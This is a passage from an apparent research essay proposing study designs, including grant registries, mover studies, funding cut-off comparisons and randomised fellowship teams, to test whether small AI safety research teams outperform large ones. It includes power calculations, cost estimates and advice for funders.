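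The test for chance also shows how much of a lead is luck. In the invented field with unequal talent, the winning teams led the average by 0.22 results per head in one year and by 0.04 in the next, so about four fifths of their lead was luck. The remaining fifth came from talent, so a lasting lead is not enough to show that team size matters.

Four designs could supply these tests. They run from cheap to expensive, and the cheap ones leave more of the rival explanations standing.

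### A public list of funded teams

On the day they make each award, funders could publish how many people will do the work, when they start and what question they will study. They would add the outcome later.

Existing lists lack most of this information. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report covers 27 grants totaling $1.65 million, gives the sum and purpose of each, and names all but two recipients. One grant paid $48,000 for research engineers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and another paid up to $200,000 for salaries and computing at David Krueger's new group in Cambridge, but the entries don't give the number of engineers or students.

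Lists of organisations have a different gap because they can miss small groups that have closed. The count that put technical safety research at about 600 people includes 70 organisations and gives a closing year for only three. The analyst compiled it in 2025 by searching the web, which would have made it hard to find a group of four that broke up in 2022.

Outcomes are harder to collect than headcounts because many people don't reply to surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 46% of the alumni of the programme's first four rounds completed a survey in 2024, and that 78% of those 72 people were working on alignment. If none of the alumni who didn't respond were working on alignment, the true share was 36%, and if all of them were, it was 90%. A funder can encourage reporting by holding back the last tenth of a grant until the team files a one-page report, and paying it whether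 or not the work succeeded.

Such a list would address survivorship bias. After a few years it would also show whether the top teams keep their lead, and the start dates would let an analyst compare teams that entered a subfield in the same year. It would not correct for self-selection, since strong people could still gather in the small teams.

It would also miss groups that never asked for money, and a single funder's list could be biased in the other direction. A Long-Term Future Fund manager wrote in 2021 that he often hesitated to pay for doctorates because most of the people he wanted to support could get money elsewhere. The applications he saw came disproportionately from people other funders had rejected. If the same is true of small teams, one fund's records would make them look worse than they are, so the list should cover several funders.

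### Researchers who change teams

An investigator could follow individual researchers and compare what each one produces in teams of different sizes. This controls for fixed differences in ability. The study would need a log of who each researcher worked with each month and every project they began, including the ones they dropped.

Fellowships are a good place to start the logs. London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs runs a 13-week programme in which everybody works in a team of three or four. According to *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*, 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Their employers include OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Geodesic Research, which has a handful of staff. People who start in teams of similar size therefore move to organisations of very different sizes, and the programme could ask them all to keep a log from their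 first day.

The design has the same weaknesses as the citation studies, since a researcher may carry a half-finished idea to her new team or find better colleagues there. To reduce these problems, the investigator could count only projects that began after the move, which excludes most half-finished ideas, and give more weight to moves that researchers did not plan, as when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. The people who left still chose where to go next, so only the timing of such a move is outside their control.

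### Applicants on either side of a cut-off

Where a funder scores applications, a regression discontinuity could compare the teams on either side of the cut-off, as it did for the funds' star ratings. Such scores exist at the Long-Term Future Fund, where four of the six managers gave one of the 2021 grants the highest possible score.

However, few selection processes in the field follow a score strictly. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, each applicant for empirical research in summer 2026 got a composite score, weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills.

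MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 of the last-stage applicants into tenths by score. Mentors shortlisted 19% of the lowest tenth, 30% of the third-lowest, 2% of the fourth, 28% of the fifth, 16% of the sixth and 38% of the highest. The commentary describes people in the bottom tenths as almost never shortlisted, which doesn't match these figures. The figures don't show a score above which applicants got places, so an investigator would have no clean cut-off to use.

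Part of the reason is that applicants can get in by other routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes a group of 14 people who had failed the scoring stage. Mentors shortlisted eight of them anyway, possibly through a separate selection process run by one mentor, Neel Nanda. Applicants can also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of the applicants (569) had applied in an earlier round, so some people below this year's cutoff will be above next year's. Teams rejected by one funder may also get money from another. In the 2021 round, the Long-Term Future Fund referred two grants worth $120,000 to private donors.

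Even with a perfectly sharp funding cut-off, comparing teams just above and below it would usually measure the effect of funding rather than size, because teams on both sides may have four members. It would measure size only if the award fixed the headcount. For example, a funder might offer twelve salaries to groups that score 80 or more and four salaries to groups that score from 60 to 79. Groups that scored 79 and 80 would be about equally good, but the one that scored 80 would be three times the size. With 27 grants in a round, though, only a few would fall near the line, so it would take many rounds to collect enough cases.

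### Fellows and questions assigned at random

Random assignment rules out the most rival explanations, but it also takes the most resources. LASR Labs already has much of the process in place. Its participants spend a week assessing a handful of projects and say which they prefer. Staff then match them into teams, which have 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. A computer could instead assign participants at random to teams of different sizes.

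Both people and questions need to be randomly assigned, because staff would otherwise give the big questions to the big teams. One design uses blocks of 24 fellows and three questions. Twelve fellows, picked at random, form three teams of four, and each team takes one question. The other twelve form a single team that takes all three questions and divides the work as it likes.

Both halves of the block then have the same questions and the same number of people per question, and only the grouping differs. A laboratory head with twelve staff faces this choice, which the crisis-map experiment did not test. If the team of twelve splits itself into three groups of four and does just as well, that is also useful to know, because it would mean that a large team can get the benefit of small groups by organising itself. Each question also gets two independent answers, which can be checked against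 each other.

The study should also control for supervision. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so a team of twelve in that programme would either have about ten mentors or lose most of them. Both halves of the study should have one supervisor for every four fellows, with supervisors assigned at random.

The design controls for self-selection, survivorship and easy problems. Chance is the only rival explanation left, and more blocks would reduce it. Running the study in a fellowship limits it, because twelve weeks is short for a team of twelve strangers and most fellows are early in their careers. Like the earlier experiments, the design excludes any benefit small teams get from attracting able people. It also excludes any benefit they get from choosing better questions.

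A part-time programme could supply more teams. *SPAR Spring 2026* announced more than 130 three-month projects, which its organisers call the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship. The study would have to count hours, because participants work 5 to 20 hours a week and a person on one project can therefore work four times as much as a person on another.

### What counts as a result

The investigators should define the outcome before any team starts. A reasonable choice is the time a team takes to reach a main finding that an independent group then reproduces with the team's code and data.

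The study should count how many reproduced results each group has by a set date, such as 12 months after each team's start, with zero for every unfinished team. Comparing average completion times would leave out teams that never finish. Suppose three of ten small teams finish in three months and the other seven never do, while all ten large teams finish in five months. The small teams would look two months faster, but their 40 people produced three results (0.075 per person), while the 120 people in large teams produced ten (0.083 per person).

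The study has to measure everyone's output from the same starting point and over the same length of time. In MATS's publication records, 12 of the 87 fellows in the ninth cohort had published after about six months, while 31 of the 33 sixth-cohort fellows who stayed for the extension had published after about two years.

The quality of a result is a matter of judgement, so the raters should not know who produced it. Researchers would have to remove names, affiliations and acknowledgments from each paper, then ask the raters afterwards to guess the size of the team. If the raters guess well, the blinding failed. Mentors' ratings are no substitute. MATS found that their average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four consecutive cohorts, which could mean that the cohorts were equally good or that mentors grade fellows against what they expect.

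In calculating output per person, the study should count supervisors and people who quit, and it should record computing and AI agents separately. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, each fellow gets $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, or nearly $17,000 a month, and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. In both programmes computing costs roughly as much as the stipend or more, so a headcount leaves out about half of the combined cost. The simplest remedy is to give every participant the same computing budget, whatever the team's size, and to log how the teams use it.

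The investigators should also publish their analysis plan in advance. Leibel and Bornmann compared two studies of disruption that differed on six choices, covering the database, the citation window, extreme papers and three control variables, and reached opposite conclusions. A study of safety teams would involve at least as many choices, made by people who already have a view on small teams.

### How many people it would take

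Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A common target is 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. If n people are in each arm (each of the groups under comparison) and individual output has standard deviation σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To reach the target, the true difference δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives roughly

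n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

Research output varies a great deal. Someone with a 20% chance of producing one result during the study has an average output of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, twice the average. A study would then need 16 × 8² = 1,024 people per arm to detect a 25% difference in output per person, but only 16 × 2² = 64 to detect a doubling.

These figures assume that teammates succeed or fail independently. If their outputs are correlated, the number of people needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is team size and ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3 for teams of four and 2.1 for teams of twelve. A study that compares these two sizes, with equal numbers of people in each arm, needs 1.7 times as many people, the average of the two multipliers.

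| Difference in output per head | People per arm, independent luck | People per arm, shared luck | Both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,024 | about 1,740 | about 3,480 |
| 50% | 256 | about 435 | about 870 |
| 100% | 64 | about 109 | about 218 |

A trial that split a MATS cohort of about 120 fellows evenly between small and large teams would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if small teams produced about 2.35 times as much per head. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. At 120 fellows each, a good chance of detecting a doubling would take two cohorts, a 50% difference two and a half years, and a 25% difference nearly ten years. Even a trial that randomly assigned all 600 or so technical safety researchers would miss most differences smaller than about 60%.

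A study that is too small can do harm by producing an inflated estimate that people then quote. With 60 people per arm, the estimated advantage of small teams would have to reach about 93% to be statistically significant. If the true advantage were 25%, a single cohort would probably show no significant difference, and any significant advantage it did show for small teams would be nearly four times too large.

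The correlation of 0.1 may also be too low. When a team has a single project that works or fails as a whole, the correlation is close to 1, and the effective sample size is roughly the number of teams. Detecting a doubling would then take 64 teams per arm, or 256 people in teams of four and 768 in teams of twelve.

A more common outcome would allow a much smaller study. More than 80% of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced papers. If the outcome were writing a paper and everyone had an 80% chance of doing so, the standard deviation would be half the average, and 64 people per arm would be enough to detect a 25% difference, before allowing for shared luck. But most fellows write a paper anyway, and the results that made small teams famous are much rarer. If the outcome were a notable result that one person in twenty achieves, detecting even a doubling would take about 300 people per arm.

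Better use of background data would help only a little. Adjusting for what applicants report about themselves reduces the required sample by the share of the variation that the reports explain. That share was 8% to 34% for mentors' ratings in MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which would reduce the 1,024 to between about 680 and 940.

A study that follows people who change teams has a similar limit. If r is the correlation between a person's output in one period and the next, the study needs 16(1 − r)(σ/δ)² people, each observed in both sizes of team. When output depends mostly on talent, r is high and the study needs far fewer people. In the invented field with unequal talent, r is only about 0.17 because most of the variation from year to year is luck, so detecting a 25% difference would still take about 850 people who had moved.

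### Cost, refusals and trivial results

At MATS's rates, stipends and computing for ten weeks come to about $30,000 a fellow. A study that could detect a doubling would involve about $6.5 million of fellowships, and one that could detect a 25% difference more than $100 million, excluding housing and mentors. Fellowships already spend this money, however. The extra cost would be for raters, reproductions and follow-up. The programme would also answer half as many questions, because each would go to two groups. A programme that can't accept this could assign different questions at random to each arm, but it would need more teams to make up for the added noise.

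Applicants might also refuse to let a computer choose their team. Current fellows do accept less than their first choice. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, only 40 of the 108 people (37%) who accepted places for summer 2026 went to the mentor group they had ranked first. But they knew which group they were joining when they accepted, and nobody had changed the size of their team.

The lottery should therefore come before the offers, and the analysis should count everyone in the arm the lottery gave them, even if they switch. If a fifth of the people assigned to large teams end up in small ones, the measured gap is 80% of the true one, and the study needs about 56% more people to be as sensitive. The organisers should also ask each applicant beforehand which size they would prefer. The TopCoder developers worked far fewer hours when they had no say, so the answers would help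 show whether small teams help everybody or only the people who wanted one.

A harder objection is that speed may be worth little. LASR Labs warns applicants in its announcement that two equally well-executed projects "can differ enormously in how much they matter", and a team could reach a reproducible result first by picking a trivial question. Randomly assigning questions prevents this if experienced researchers first screen the list for importance. Blind raters could score the results again after two years, when it is clearer which ones others have used.

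Screening the list takes away a possible strength of small teams, the freedom to find a better question. The organisers could test this by letting half the teams of each size choose their own questions and having the raters judge the choices. Learning whether freedom helps small teams more than large ones would require far more teams, so the result would be suggestive at best.

### What a funder can decide meanwhile

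For a funder making grants this year, the people matter more than the headcount, at least by one fund manager's estimates. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in 2021 that he would be very excited to buy an extra hour of a median junior safety researcher's time for $50 and would lean against it at $200. He said he could go four times higher or lower depending on the candidate, a sixteenfold range from the weakest to the strongest. No plausible effect of team size comes close to that, so a strong group of ten is a better choice than an ordinary group of four.

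Size can still matter when total output is equal. The same manager said he would rather have ten researchers who each produced 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produced one, because every additional person in a field adds to the communication needed. He also set a high bar for people who wanted to work alone for a long time. He made an exception for Adam Shimi, who had a doctorate and was getting about an hour a week of informal mentorship from an established researcher, Evan Hubinger. That much mentorship takes little time, and a funder could make it a condition of grants to individuals.

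After a team's first success, the funder could renew the grant at the same headcount for a year before paying for growth. Continued results would make luck a less likely explanation for the team's success, and growth couldn't be the reason for a slowdown.

Funders could also collect some of the missing evidence while awarding grants. When a funder likes an application but has no view on how large the team should be, it can ask for two budgets, one for four people and one for eight, and choose between them by coin toss without giving anything up. If ten applications a year qualified, one funder would need about 13 years to reach 64 teams of each size. Ten such funders using the same form and pooling their records would need less than a year and a half.
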